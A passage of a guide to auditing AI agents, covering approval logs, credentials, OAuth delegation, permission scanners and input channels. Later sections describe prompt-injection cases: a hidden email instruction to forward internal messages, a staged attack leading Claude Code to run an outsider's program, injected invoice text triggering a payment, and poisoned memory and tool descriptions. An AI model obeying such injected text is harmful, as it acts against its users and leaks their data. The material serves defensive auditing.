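The claim "Our agent is safe" contains none of them. The requirement to name who writes the records is the least familiar, but how far an auditor can trust a record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it. The rest of the method adapts ordinary assurance practice. Before accepting a job under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside financial audits, practitioners ask whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can obtain the evidence.

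For a claim that every action of some kind met a policy, there are three possible verdicts.

- Contradicted: the records establish that at least one authentic action covered by the claim broke the policy. If the violation consists of something missing, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant time.
- Supported: there is evidence that the records captured every action the claim covers, and each of those actions met the policy.
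- Undecidable: the records establish neither of these, and the auditors name the record that is missing.

This method extends the framework of Nian and colleagues, who judged one action at a time. A claim about a whole month is harder to support because auditors also need evidence that they have found all of the month's actions.

### The email case

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* demonstrates the verdicts on a constructed case, without running an agent. A firm's document agent reads one folder, summarises it and emails documents. The firm states that a person approves every external email, but its policy, P-7 version 3, covers only external emails with attachments. Each of these must fall within a grant that a signed-in person approved before the email was sent. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, so that nobody can swap the file afterwards. One grant may list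 several documents for the same recipient, but a grant that the agent obtained for itself doesn't count.

The checkable version of the claim is that all such emails the agent sent in March 2026 met version 3 of P-7. This is narrower than the firm's original sentence because it excludes emails without attachments. Three records bear on the claim. The harness writes the agent log, the authorization server writes a log of grants, and the mail gateway, through which every external email must pass, writes a log of deliveries. The paper then varies the evidence in five ways, labeled States A to E.

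In State A, the auditors have only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and lets the agent email any domain, although the task involves only one outside lawyer. They can report that the permission is too broad. But they cannot settle the claim about March, because a configuration contains no emails.

In State B, the auditors have all three logs for an email labelled tx-19. The authorization server recorded a user's approval for the same recipient and file at 10:02:11. The agent log recorded the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway recorded its delivery one second later with a matching hash. This email met the policy, but the auditors still have to match every other delivery in March before they can support the claim.

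The email in State C, tx-23, went to a press address. The agent log contains a user's confirmation in the chat interface but names no grant. The gateway recorded the delivery. The authorization server's log is complete for the period when someone could have approved the email, and it contains no grant covering the email. The email therefore broke P-7 and contradicts the claim about March. The user may well have wanted to send it, but the log entry establishes only that the interface recorded a confirmation under that user's account. The case relies here on a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, according to which such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

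In State D, the agent log has an entry for tx-31 that names no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to entries in the other logs. The firm lost the authorization server's log for that hour while moving its storage. A grant may or may not have existed, so the verdict on this email is undecidable, and the auditors report the lost log as a separate fault in record-keeping. If the missing hour had been one when somebody could have approved tx-23, the lost log might have held the grant for tx-23, and the contradiction in State C would no longer stand.

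In State E, the agent log's signatures and hash chain are valid. The log has three external emails with attachments, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the extra email by an unlogged route, the harness may have dropped its entry, or a person may have used the same account. No grant matches the email, so it is a violation if the agent sent it. The verdict is undecidable until another record identifies the sender, as a client identifier in the gateway's log would have done.

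### Two histories with the same records

The email case is an illustration, but *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* also contains a proof that some records can never support a claim, however carefully auditors read them. The proof makes four assumptions:

- The audited party is the agent together with its operating team. This party keeps its own records and can sign them. It can leave out an action, but it never invents one.
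- An independent writer, such as the mail gateway, accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party cannot alter or forge these records.
- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the holder of that account gave the approval.
- A complete record contains every event of its kind during its period.

A decision rule that works from the records alone is sound if it supports only true claims and contradicts only false ones. Two different histories of the same month can produce identical agent logs. In one, the agent sends emails a and b, both with valid grants. In the other, it also sends email c without a grant, and the harness leaves c out of the log.

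Let R be the records that the rule uses and D(R) its verdict. If the rule uses only the agent log, R is the same in both histories, so D(R) is too. Since "supported" would be wrong in the history that includes c and "contradicted" would be wrong in the one without it, a sound rule can only return "undecidable".

### Three conditions for supporting a claim

The paper derives three necessary conditions from this argument. The first is coverage, which requires evidence that would reveal any additional action, such as the log of a gateway that every email must pass through. Suppose the claim is true, but someone could add a violating action to the month's history without changing any independent record. The audited party could leave that action out of its own log too, so a history where the claim is true and one where it is false would have the same records. A sound rule therefore can't support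 the claim.

Reconciling the agent log with this record is like tracing third-party confirmations into a company's books in a financial audit. With an agent, there may be no independent record to trace from, because by default only the harness records what the agent does.

Coverage alone doesn't establish that anybody approved the emails. If the gateway records every email but only the agent's own interface records approvals, the interface could log a confirmation for an email that nobody approved. The records could then be the same as if every email had been approved. The assumption that the audited party never invents actions doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't cover approvals. To support the claim that every email was approved, auditors need an independent record of each approval.

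The approval also has to include the arguments relevant to the policy. If the record shows only that a person approved "send email", she may have agreed to a different recipient. P-7 therefore requires the grant to include the recipient and the attachment's hash. The paper calls this condition authorization bound to an action's arguments.

The final condition is that the log must be complete as well as intact. Signatures and hash chains protect the entries that auditors receive. This protection is stronger if an outside party keeps a checkpoint, a copy of the chain's fingerprint at some moment, because the operator could otherwise rewrite the whole chain and sign it again. But if the agent sends an email that the harness never logs, the signatures, hashes and checkpoints are all still valid, just as they would be if no email had been sent. Auditors therefore need a second record to tell whether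 the log is complete.

Meeting the three conditions doesn't guarantee that the records support the claim. For example, a gateway log is weak evidence of coverage if the agent can send emails by another route. The assumptions are also generous, since one IT administrator may control both the agent and the gateway, or several managers may share a login. Without these assumptions, more histories are possible and the claim is harder to support, so the paper's negative results still hold. But findings that the records contradict the claim become less certain, because a grant missing from an unreliable log may have existed. Auditors should therefore find out who can change each record and who can use each approver's account before they apply the decision rule.

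### Why one exception is enough to contradict a claim

Contradicting the claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. In State C, the gateway's log establishes that tx-23 was delivered, and the agent's own entry establishes that the agent sent it. The grant log is complete and contains no grant for it. Under the assumptions, every history that fits those records includes this unapproved email, so the claim is false. The verdict would be the same even if the firm had lost the records of every other email. To support the claim, the auditors would need to rule out a violation anywhere in March.

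This asymmetry comes from the word "every". If the firm claimed that at least 99% of its emails met the policy, one exception would not disprove it, and the auditors would have to estimate how many emails there were and how many broke the policy. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* leaves aside sampling and materiality (how large an error must be to matter to the people relying on the audit). A claim about every email is false whether one email in ten thousand was unapproved or five thousand were, so auditors should report the number and seriousness of the exceptions along with the verdict.

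### Signed logs and approval of every action

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* argues that no signature can reveal an event that nobody recorded, so a signed, tamper-evident log isn't a full audit trail, though vendors may offer it as one. Signed logs are still useful because, if an outside party holds a checkpoint of the hash chain, the operator can't change an embarrassing entry unnoticed, and the preserved entries can help contradict a claim. Unrecorded events also limit what the AI Act's record-keeping rule can do. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging of events, but it doesn't specify which records settle a given claim or who should write them.

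A stricter design would require a person to approve each action separately. The paper warns that this may invite automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without much thought. It favors approval of a limited batch, which auditors can still check because the grant lists what it covers. This is reasonable, but the paper doesn't measure how carefully people read batches compared with single requests. Someone could approve a list of twenty documents without reading it as easily as they could approve twenty separate prompts. The stronger argument for a batch grant is that it records exactly what the person accepted, though no record can establish how well they understood it.

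The researchers have not tested the method. They propose a test in which someone plants known violations in a full set of records, then deletes fields or whole records and re-signs a shortened log. Auditors would apply the method to the damaged records, and the researchers would time each check and count correct verdicts, correct uses of "undecidable" and false contradictions. Until somebody runs this test, there is no evidence about how often auditors would misapply the rule or how long a claim takes to settle. The results would affect how useful the proofs are, but not whether they are valid.

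### Other common claims

The paper applies the same approach to several claims that operators often make.

| Claim | What would settle it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented" | Versions of the model, tools and controls in the run records, matched with the versions in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the controls around it |
| "Every external action is in our log" | Reconciliation with an independent record that every such action must reach | Actions that bypassed every recorded path |
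| "The agent follows policy P" | The version in force, and records with every field that the policy needs | Rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" | Signatures and a checkpoint that another party holds, plus a second record to test completeness | Whether tampering is impossible; events that no second record covers |
| "Our evaluation shows that the agent catches excess permissions" | The version evaluated, and results for each data source beside a trivial baseline | Performance in a new deployment |

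The paper illustrates the last claim with CatchBench, a benchmark by some of the same researchers that includes 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. A method based on OWASP guidance was used to find configurations that grant more than the task needs. Its overall F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms, was 0.654, compared with 0.601 for flagging every configuration. On two of the six sources, the method did slightly worse than flagging everything. Its best score on any source was 0.961, but on that source another rule scored a perfect 1 and used only the order of declarations in the configuration. A company that advertised only the overall score would leave out nearly everything a buyer needs to interpret it.

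### The refund claim

The hypothetical retailer states that "a person approves every refund above €200". Before anyone opens September's records, the auditors and the agent's owner agree on the following version of that claim.

| Element | Agreed wording |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | The written refund rule in force in September 2026: the agent may pay up to €200 automatically, and a person must approve a larger refund. An approval counts only if a signed-in employee gave it before payment and it names the order and the amount. |
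| Actions and period | Every single refund above €200 that the agent paid from 1 to 30 September 2026, by the time of payment |
| Records and writers | The payment ledger, written by the payment system; the approval record, written by the approval system; the agent log, written by the harness |
| Contradicted | The ledger shows that the agent paid such a refund, and the approval record, complete for the time when somebody could have approved it, contains no valid approval |
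| Supported | The ledger is complete for September and identifies the agent's payments, and every refund above €200 has a valid approval |
| Undecidable | Anything else, with the missing record named |
| Out of reach | Whether the approver read the ticket, and whether the customer deserved the refund |

The €200 threshold comes from the written rule, not the software's settings, so a €300 refund would need approval even if somebody had raised the automatic limit. The approved amount also has to match the ledger, since approval of €210 doesn't authorise a payment of €2,100. If the agent can choose which account receives the money, the approval should name the account as well.

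The auditors need some approval records from late August, because a manager might have approved a refund on 31 August that the payment system paid the next day. Without those records, they could mistake an early approval for a missing one. They also need to confirm that the harness cannot write to the approval system. If it can, an approval there is no better as evidence than the chat confirmation in State C, and the auditors cannot support the claim.

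The ledger has to distinguish the agent's refunds from those that staff pay. If both use one credential, a large refund without approval could have come from either, as with the extra email in State E. The claim also counts each payment separately, so it doesn't cover two payments of €150 on the same order, even though together they exceed the limit. The auditors need a separate claim to test whether the agent splits refunds.

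## Credentials and permissions: testing what authority the agent holds

September's records show what the refund agent did, but its credentials determine what it could have done if a customer had tricked it or a thief had copied its key. To test these credentials, auditors list every one the agent can reach, find out who controls each and what it allows, compare the permissions granted with those used, and make calls that should fail.

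### Finding the credentials

An agent can reach a credential if it can trigger a call that uses it, even if the model never sees the credential. For example, a database tool usually logs in with its own password. The agent can't read that password, but it can use whatever access the tool passes on.

| Place | What auditors look for |
|---|---|
| Identity directory and secret store | The agent's registered accounts, keys and certificates |
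| Files and environment variables | Keys in configuration files, in source code and its history, and in the settings that the operating system passes to the harness |
| Connected tools | Passwords and tokens with which each tool logs in to other systems |
| Host machine | Employee or cloud logins that any program on the machine can use |
| Outside services | Tokens for the organisation's systems that a supplier stores |
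| Text the agent reads | Keys that people have pasted into tickets, documents or chats |

The host machine matters most for agents that can run commands. A coding agent on a developer's laptop may be able to use nearly every login the developer has. Tokens held by a supplier are the easiest to miss, because no search of the organisation's own machines will find them. Auditors can instead ask the administrator of each important system for its list of connected applications.

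Keys pasted into support tickets are a risk when an agent can read those tickets. After its support cases were stolen in 2025, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare searched their text and found 104 of its own API tokens (Cloudflare, 2025). It had never asked customers for them, but people paste keys and logs into tickets when they want help. Scanning programs can find many such keys by their format. Auditors should record only a fingerprint of each key they find, so that nobody can steal the keys from their working papers.

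### Owner, issuer, expiry, permissions and other users

For each credential, auditors need to know the owner, the issuer, the permissions, the expiry date and any users other than the agent. The owner is the person who can decide to withdraw the credential. The issuer is the system that created it, and is the best source for its permissions and expiry date because the agent's team may have an outdated list. Other users are the hardest to identify because the owner may not know about them. To find them, auditors can search the issuer's log for activity from machines that don't run the agent, or at times when the agent was idle.

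At the constructed retailer, the harness holds a key that never expires. It exchanges the key for access tokens, each valid for 60 minutes, and presents those tokens to other systems. Anyone who copied the key could keep obtaining new tokens until somebody revoked the key, but an auditor who looked only at a token would record a lifetime of 60 minutes. Auditors therefore have to trace each token back to the credential that obtained it and record the longest lifetime in the chain.

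The issuer's log also shows token requests made with the key every night from a machine that doesn't run the harness. These come from a batch job. An auditor can therefore use the payment ledger to attribute a refund to the agent only if the ledger also records something that distinguishes the two programs, such as the machine's address.

### How authority passes from a person to an agent

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent should obtain authority through existing internet standards. An Internet Engineering Task Force working group adopted the draft and replaced it in September 2026 with *AI Identity Management System* (AIMS), the source of the rule about chat confirmations in the email case. AIMS is still a draft and creates no legal duty, but auditors can use it to judge whether an organisation's credential policy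 is good enough.

The draft relies on OAuth, a standard that lets an application use part of a person's account without learning the password. When a person delegates authority to an agent, the exchange goes as follows.

1. The agent sends the person to an authorization server, usually in a web browser.
2. The person signs in there and approves the access that the agent has requested.
3. The server gives the agent a code.
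4. The agent returns the code and proves its own identity with its own credential.
5. The server issues an access token. One field, `client_id`, names the agent, and another, `sub`, names the person.
6. The agent presents the token to the system it wants to use, which checks both names and the token's other fields before it allows the call.

An agent can also obtain a token on its own behalf, with no person in the exchange. The refund agent does this for small refunds. The customer who writes the ticket has no authority over the retailer's payment system and so can't delegate any. The agent's authority comes from the retailer, so the auditors should look for the retailer's decision to grant it, not for a customer's name in the token.

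Authority passes through more levels when an agent hands work to sub-agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes five levels: the person, the organisation that runs the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents and the systems they call. Authority should narrow at each level. A sub-agent that summarises documents needs permission to read them, but not the main agent's permission to change them.

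The survey gives an example of what happens when authority doesn't narrow as an agent delegates a task. Someone asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment, and the main agent forwards the request to a finance sub-agent without the read-only limit. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The payment system can identify its caller but cannot detect that the person authorized only a summary. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none.

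OAuth lets an agent or tool exchange its token for one with fewer permissions, or for a transaction token, which is tied to a single transaction. If the transaction token includes the amount, a thief can't reuse it for a larger payment. Auditors compare the tokens before and after each exchange. The new token should have no extra permissions, still identify any person who delegated the authority, and expire no later than the task needs. Kasselman and colleagues also warn against tools that forward the agent's token to other services. Auditors can detect this by comparing token fingerprints in the logs. If the same fingerprint appears at the tool and at the service behind it, the tool passed the token on.

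Several of the draft's other requirements are just as easy to check. Each agent must have exactly one identifier, and its credentials must have an expiry time. The model must not have access to credentials, because a prompt injection could lead it to disclose them. To test this, auditors can search saved prompts and tool results for keys. The draft also calls static API keys an "antipattern" because they don't identify the agent, usually last a long time and are hard to replace. The refund agent's permanent key fails the expiry requirement, although the agent's tokens pass.

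The draft leaves policy and compliance criteria to each organisation and doesn't specify which permissions a particular agent should have, so a retailer could follow it closely and still let its refund agent delete orders. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that the draft's minimum audit fields include the action requested but not details such as an email's recipient.

### What each identity design lets an auditor prove

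Organisations commonly give agents access in one of four ways, which differ in what the receiving system can record and therefore in what an auditor can prove afterwards.

| Design | What an auditor can prove from the receiving system's log | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | Something with access to the account made the call | Which program or person it was |
| The user's own token | The call used that user's authority | Whether the user or the agent made it |
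| Separate agent identity | The call used this agent's credential | Who asked for the work, if anyone |
| Short-lived delegated token | The call used this agent's credential and authority from a named user, before a set time | Whether the user wanted this particular action |

An agent that uses the user's own token can do everything the user can do, and its calls look like the user's. If an employee denies having deleted a file, the log can't show whether the employee or the agent deleted it. Using the user's token is convenient, and it can look harmless in an access review because it adds no new account or permission.

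Delegated tokens provide the most evidence, but ordinary OAuth permissions are coarse. A permission to send email doesn't specify the recipient or purpose, so approval of an individual action needs its own record. Delegated tokens also suit only agents that act for somebody. For the refund agent's automatic payments, a separate agent identity with short-lived tokens would be enough if the batch job had its own identity.

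On agent platforms, one customer may run many copies of an agent at once. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) adapts AIMS to such platforms and gives each agent an identifier that nobody can reassign. If a platform reused identifiers, an auditor could mistake an old log entry for a record of a newer agent's work.

None of these designs proves that the named agent made the call if somebody could have copied its credential. Most keys and tokens are bearer credentials, which work for whoever holds them. Some newer tokens also require proof that the caller holds a matching private key, so a stolen token is useless by itself. According to *Authorization Architectures*, even this proof doesn't show that the model chose the action for an authorized purpose. The survey concludes that no single type of credential is sufficient and recommends combining a runtime identity, delegated authority,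 proof of possession and a record of the chain.

### Permissions granted and permissions used

Auditors get the list of granted permissions from the issuer, including any that the agent inherits through a group or role. They get the list of used permissions from the systems that received the calls, since the agent log could omit some. Comparing the two lists can reveal three kinds of problem:

- A permission granted but never used may be unnecessary.
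- A permission used but not on the granted list suggests that the agent has another credential, which the inventory missed.
- A refused attempt shows that the agent tried to do something beyond its permissions, and the auditors need to find out why.

The constructed refund agent has 23 permissions. It shares a key with a batch job, and the usage report for that key lists 9 permissions used in the 90 days to 30 September. The batch job alone may have used some of those 9. Neither program used the other 14.

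The usage report covers three months, although the audit covers one, because permissions for rare tasks would otherwise look unnecessary. Even 90 days can be too short. A task that comes up at random times, once a year on average, has a 78% chance of not coming up in a given 90-day period (*e* to the power of −90/365). So auditors should ask the owner to justify each unused permission before recommending its removal. They can then remove it from the test copy and run both ordinary and rare tasks there.

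An agent may also use a permission it doesn't need. For example, it might read a customer's full order history for every refund when the latest order would do. The auditors should rank unused permissions by the harm they allow, because the number of permissions is a poor measure of the danger. If one of the 14 allowed the agent to change the bank account that receives a refund, that permission could matter more than the other 13 together.

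### What automated scanners can and can't find

Some scanners look for excessive permissions in an agent's configuration, without usage data. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which the previous section used to illustrate evaluation claims, is the best available test of these scanners. It collects 1,187 configurations, each of which gives a task or role and lists the agent's capabilities. A scanner has to flag the capabilities that the task doesn't need.

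The benchmark scores scanners by F1, which combines two rates. Precision (*P*) is the share of flagged capabilities that are excessive, and recall (*R*) is the share of excessive capabilities that the scanner flags.

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A useless method can still get a respectable score. Suppose the refund agent needs the nine permissions it uses and none of the other 14. A scanner that flagged all 23 as unnecessary would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 14/23, for an F1 of 0.76. Removing every flagged permission would leave the agent unable to pay refunds.

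That is why CatchBench compares each scanner with a rule that flags everything. The OWASP-based scanner, which combines five rules, scored 0.654 overall, only slightly above the 0.601 for flagging everything. Its recall was 0.910, which implies a precision of about 0.51, compared with about 0.43 for flagging everything. Roughly half of the scanner's flags were therefore false alarms. Results varied widely among the six sources.

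| Source of configurations | How the researchers decided what was excessive | Scanner's F1 | F1 for flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI, a framework for building agents | Two AI models had to agree | 0.448 | 0.388 |
| n8n, a workflow automation tool | Two AI models had to agree | 0.411 | 0.154 |
| MCP servers, which offer tools to agents | Two AI models had to agree | 0.644 | 0.654 |
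| InjecAgent, a prompt injection benchmark | The attacker's tools counted as excessive | 0.961 | 0.750 |
| SWE-agent, a coding agent | Capabilities unused in a recorded run counted as excessive | 0.570 | 0.574 |
| Synthetic configurations | The researchers added excessive capabilities | 0.842 | 0.763 |

The scanner's lowest score, 0.411 on the n8n configurations, was also its largest improvement over flagging everything. Excessive capabilities were rare there, about 8% of the total, so flagging everything did very badly. The scanner scored 0.961 on InjecAgent's configurations, but a rule based only on declaration order did even better because those configurations always list the needed tool first. A high score there is therefore weak evidence that a scanner can judge what a task needs.

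An AI model did somewhat better than the scanner, scoring 0.695 against 0.648 on the 1,182 configurations that both assessed. Zhao and colleagues used a model that had not helped decide the correct answers, because one that had would be graded partly against its own judgments. Even so, models may share preferences, and the model's scores on the three sources that other models had labelled ranged from 0.362 to 0.744. The SWE-agent labels have a different weakness, which the refund agent's usage report shares, because a capability that one run didn't use may still be necessary for another.

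A scanner with these results is useful for choosing which permissions to examine first, especially across hundreds of agents. It can't support a finding by itself, and a clean scan is weak evidence that an agent's permissions are appropriate.

### Calls that ought to fail

A list of permissions describes what the settings allow. To check that the receiving systems enforce those settings, auditors attempt a call that the settings forbid. For the refund agent, they could try to raise the automatic refund limit. They do this on the test copy, after confirming that its permissions match the live agent's.

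1. Make a permitted call, such as looking up an order, to confirm that the credential works.
2. Make the forbidden call directly to the receiving system with the same credential.
3. Save the response and the receiving system's own log entry, and check that nothing changed.
4. Repeat the permitted call.

Step 2 bypasses the model and the harness. If the auditors asked the agent to raise its limit, the model might decline, but that would not show whether the credential allows the change. The next prompt injection might get the model to attempt it. *Authorization Architectures* treats a model's choice as a proposal that another component must allow or refuse.

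The permitted calls show whether a refusal happened for the right reason. On web systems, a 403 error normally means that the system refuses the action, whereas a 401 means that it didn't accept the credential. An auditor using an expired token would get a 401 for every call, including the permitted ones, and might wrongly conclude that the system had blocked a dangerous call.

Auditors can then vary one condition at a time. They might try a permitted action on an order from another country's shop, present the token to a system it wasn't meant for, or make the call from an unfamiliar machine. Each variation tests a separate restriction, and a system may enforce some but not others.

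To test revocation, auditors confirm that a credential works, revoke it, and repeat a harmless call until the system rejects it. They should test the key and its tokens separately, because revoking the refund agent's key should stop the agent from obtaining new tokens, but an existing token could keep working for up to 60 minutes. The result depends on the receiving system. Some systems verify a token's signature themselves and may not detect a revocation, while others check with the authorization server that the token is still active. The incident response tests should determine whether the delay is acceptable in an emergency.

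Auditors should also check credentials that the organisation has revoked. They can take the revocation dates from the directory and search the receiving systems' logs for later successful calls. This requires no calls to the live system and may reveal an old key that still works.

### The Salesloft Drift token theft

In August 2025, a thief used stolen tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, a website chatbot from the software company Salesloft. Drift connected to customers' Salesforce accounts, which held their sales and support records. The tokens worked without the chatbot, so the thief didn't need to trick it.

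According to Salesloft's statement, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the intruder had access between March and June to the company's GitHub account, where it kept source code. The intruder then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens for customers' connections. In Google's account of the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that the thief copied Salesforce data from 8 August to at least 18 August. They judged that the thief mainly wanted more credentials, and saw searches of the stolen data for passwords and access keys.

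According to Cloudflare's timeline, the thief logged in with the stolen credential on 12 August and spent parts of the next few days studying how Cloudflare organised its support cases. On 17 August, the thief switched to a new network address, exported the text of the cases in just over three minutes, and then deleted the export job. Cloudflare reconstructed the events from the remaining logs. Salesloft revoked the connections on 20 August, but Cloudflare didn't learn that it was affected until 23 August.

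An inventory of Cloudflare's own machines would not have found this token. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains that the tokens were on Salesloft's side of the connection, so a customer's Salesforce data was only as safe as Salesloft's cloud. Larsen and colleagues found that the thief had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

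Calling Salesforce with a working token from a machine that the supplier doesn't use would have exposed the weakness. If Salesforce accepts the call, anyone who copies the token can use it. The customer's auditors may not be able to get the supplier's token, but they can set up a test connection with the same settings.

There is good evidence that this restriction works, because one intended victim had it in place. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* reports that somebody tried a stolen Drift token on the identity company's Salesforce account and failed because the account accepted connections only from approved network addresses. Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, described the attempts to CyberScoop, which adds that many companies skip this control because it takes laborious manual work and information from every supplier. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that attackers stole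 tokens from another supplier, Gainsight, starting in late October 2025, and that the restriction protected Okta again.

A list of approved addresses has to be narrow. The thief's first logins to Cloudflare's account came from an address in Amazon's cloud. Drift also used Amazon's cloud, so a rule that admitted all of Amazon's addresses would have allowed those logins. Even a narrow list fails if the intruder makes the calls from the supplier's own machines, so auditors should also check what a stolen token would allow. If a chatbot never needs to export every support case, an attempt to do so with its token should fail from any address.

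### The evidence from each test

| Test | Evidence to keep | What it establishes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential inventory | Directory export and lists of connected applications | Which credentials the organisation had registered on that date | It omits unregistered keys |
| Facts about a credential | Token fields, which OAuth calls claims, and the issuer's record | The named agent, any named user, the permissions and the expiry time | A short-lived token may come from a permanent key |
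| Delegation | Grant log | Which account approved the access, and when | The grant may be too broad to show what the person intended |
| Granted and used permissions | Usage report from the receiving systems | Which permissions somebody used with the credential | Rare tasks look unnecessary, and a shared credential mixes several users |
| Forbidden or revoked credential | Refused call, with the receiving system's log entry | The system refused that call at that time | The call may have failed for another reason |

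Each item should include the date and the name of the person who extracted it. A directory export from October, for example, doesn't show what the refund agent could do in September if somebody removed permissions in between, so the auditors also need the directory's history of changes.

The retailer should first give the nightly batch job its own credential, because the job uses the refund agent's permanent key and would stop if that key were revoked. The payment ledger would then distinguish the two programs' payments from that point on, but September's payments would be no easier to attribute. Next, the retailer can replace the agent's key with one that expires and remove any of the 14 unused permissions that the owner can't justify.

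## Inputs: testing what reaches the agent and who can write it

An agent's credentials limit what it can do, and the text it reads influences what it does within those limits. Anyone who can write some of that text can try to steer the agent without stealing its credentials. Auditors therefore list the channels that carry text to the model, find out who can write to each one, and plant harmless instructions to see whether the agent follows them. They also compare the data the agent read with the data its work required.

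### Why an agent may obey text it should only read

A conventional program can keep commands and data apart. When it searches a database for a customer's name, it can send the query and the name separately, so the database never runs the name as a command, whatever the customer typed. A language model has no such separation. The harness joins the standing instructions, the ticket and the tool results into one sequence of text, and the model generates its reply from all of it. Labels mark where each part came from, and developers train models to give some labels more authority than others. This training makes a model less likely to follow an instruction in a tool result, but it is a learned tendency, not a rule that software enforces.

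Ordinary work makes the boundary harder to draw. The refund agent ought to consider "Please refund my kettle", and "please refund every order on this account" has the same form. A filter that removed all requests from support tickets would also remove the ones the agent is supposed to handle.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model gives the example of an email with hidden instructions for an agent to forward a month of internal messages. The user asks only for a summary of the inbox, but if the attack works, the agent forwards the messages as though the user had asked for that too. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without picking a particular victim.

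The inbox in this example may belong to the company, run on its own server and require a valid login, but strangers still write the messages. *Authorization Architectures* therefore uses two diagrams, one showing who gave authority to whom and another showing where each piece of content came from. A tool appears in both, because the agent needs permission to use it and the text it returns may be hostile. An access review covers only the first diagram, so for the second, auditors have to trace text back to the person who typed it, not to the system that delivered it.

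*The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, July 2026) describes an attack of this kind on Claude Code, a commercial coding agent that many developers use. RCE stands for remote code execution, in which an outsider gets someone else's machine to run a program. A researcher staged the attack, so nobody lost any data. The user asked the agent to summarise a repository that contained only a simple README file. Hostile text reached the agent through the results of its tool calls, and the agent could end up running a stranger's program without asking the user. In two of ten runs, the agent inspected the program more carefully and refused to run it, and safety classifiers triggered in four. An auditor who tried the attack only once might have seen a refusal and concluded that the agent was safe.

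### Listing the channels

Auditors should build the list of input channels from what the harness sends to the model, because design documents tend to leave out channels added later. They save the complete context from a sample of runs and trace every passage to its source. If they can't tell where a passage came from, the list is missing a channel.

For each channel, they record three facts:

- who can write to it, according to the permissions of the system that holds the text
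- whether that system keeps earlier versions, with dates and authors
- what filtering takes place before the model reads the text, and what the filter looks for

The constructed refund agent's inventory looks like this.

| Channel | Source | Who can write to it | Version history | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions | Developers | Yes | A second developer reviews edits |
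| User messages | Ticket text | Any customer | Yes | Spam filter |
| Retrieved documents | Files attached to tickets | Any customer | Yes | Virus scan |
| Web pages | None | Nobody | None | None |
| Tool results | Order details; payment and email confirmations | The retailer's own systems | Yes | None |
| Tool descriptions | Definitions in the harness code | Developers | Yes | A second developer reviews edits |
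| Memory | The agent's summaries of earlier tickets | The harness, drawing on what customers wrote | No | None |
| Other agents | None directly, though a customer's assistant may write the ticket | Any customer | As for tickets | As for tickets |

Customers can therefore put text in tickets and attached files, and neither the spam filter nor the virus scan looks for instructions to an agent. Auditors should test this rather than rely on the retailer's description. On the test copy, they open a ticket through the ordinary customer form, with one random phrase in the message and another in an attached PDF. If both phrases appear in the context that the harness sends to the model, any customer can get text to the model by either route.

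The label the harness gives each channel also matters. Many developers report separate results for direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the operator's instructions, and indirect attacks, in which the hostile text arrives through a tool. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. A hostile support ticket is a direct attack if the harness presents it as a user's message, and an indirect one if the agent fetches it with a tool. An auditor who doesn't know how the harness presents the ticket can't tell which figure is more relevant.

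### Memory and tool descriptions

An organisation may approve an agent's memory and tools once and never review them again, even though the text in both can change without anyone editing the agent.

Memory lets an attack outlast the run that delivered it. A customer's ticket might falsely state that the retailer has promised them refunds without an order check. If the agent copies this claim into its summary of the ticket, it may read the claim in a later run as part of its own notes, with nothing to show that a customer wrote it. To test for this, auditors plant a harmless instruction in one ticket, let that run finish, and open an unrelated ticket from the same test customer. If the agent follows the instruction in the second run, the memory carried it over. Auditors also check whether each memory entry identifies the run and source text that produced it, since the retailer would need this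 to find and remove a bad entry.

Little research helps with this part of the audit. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers, most of them on agent security, and found that work on attacks and benchmarks was fairly mature but work on protecting persistent memory was weak. Only three of the 50 papers were audits, and 37 were preprints.

A tool description is the text a model reads to learn what a tool does and when to use it. If a developer writes it into the harness, as at the retailer, it changes only when the harness does. But many agents get descriptions from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Chen and colleagues point out that server owners can change what they offer after an organisation has connected, and that a poisoned description can make an agent behave unsafely. The Australian Signals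 Directorate and its partners add that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and that attackers publish malicious tools with names similar to those of legitimate ones.

Auditors can save a hash of each description when the organisation approves it, then compare that hash with one taken from the description in later contexts. If the hashes differ, the model has been receiving text that nobody approved. Matching hashes show only that the wording is the same, since the supplier can change the program behind a description without changing the description itself.

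### A safe injection test

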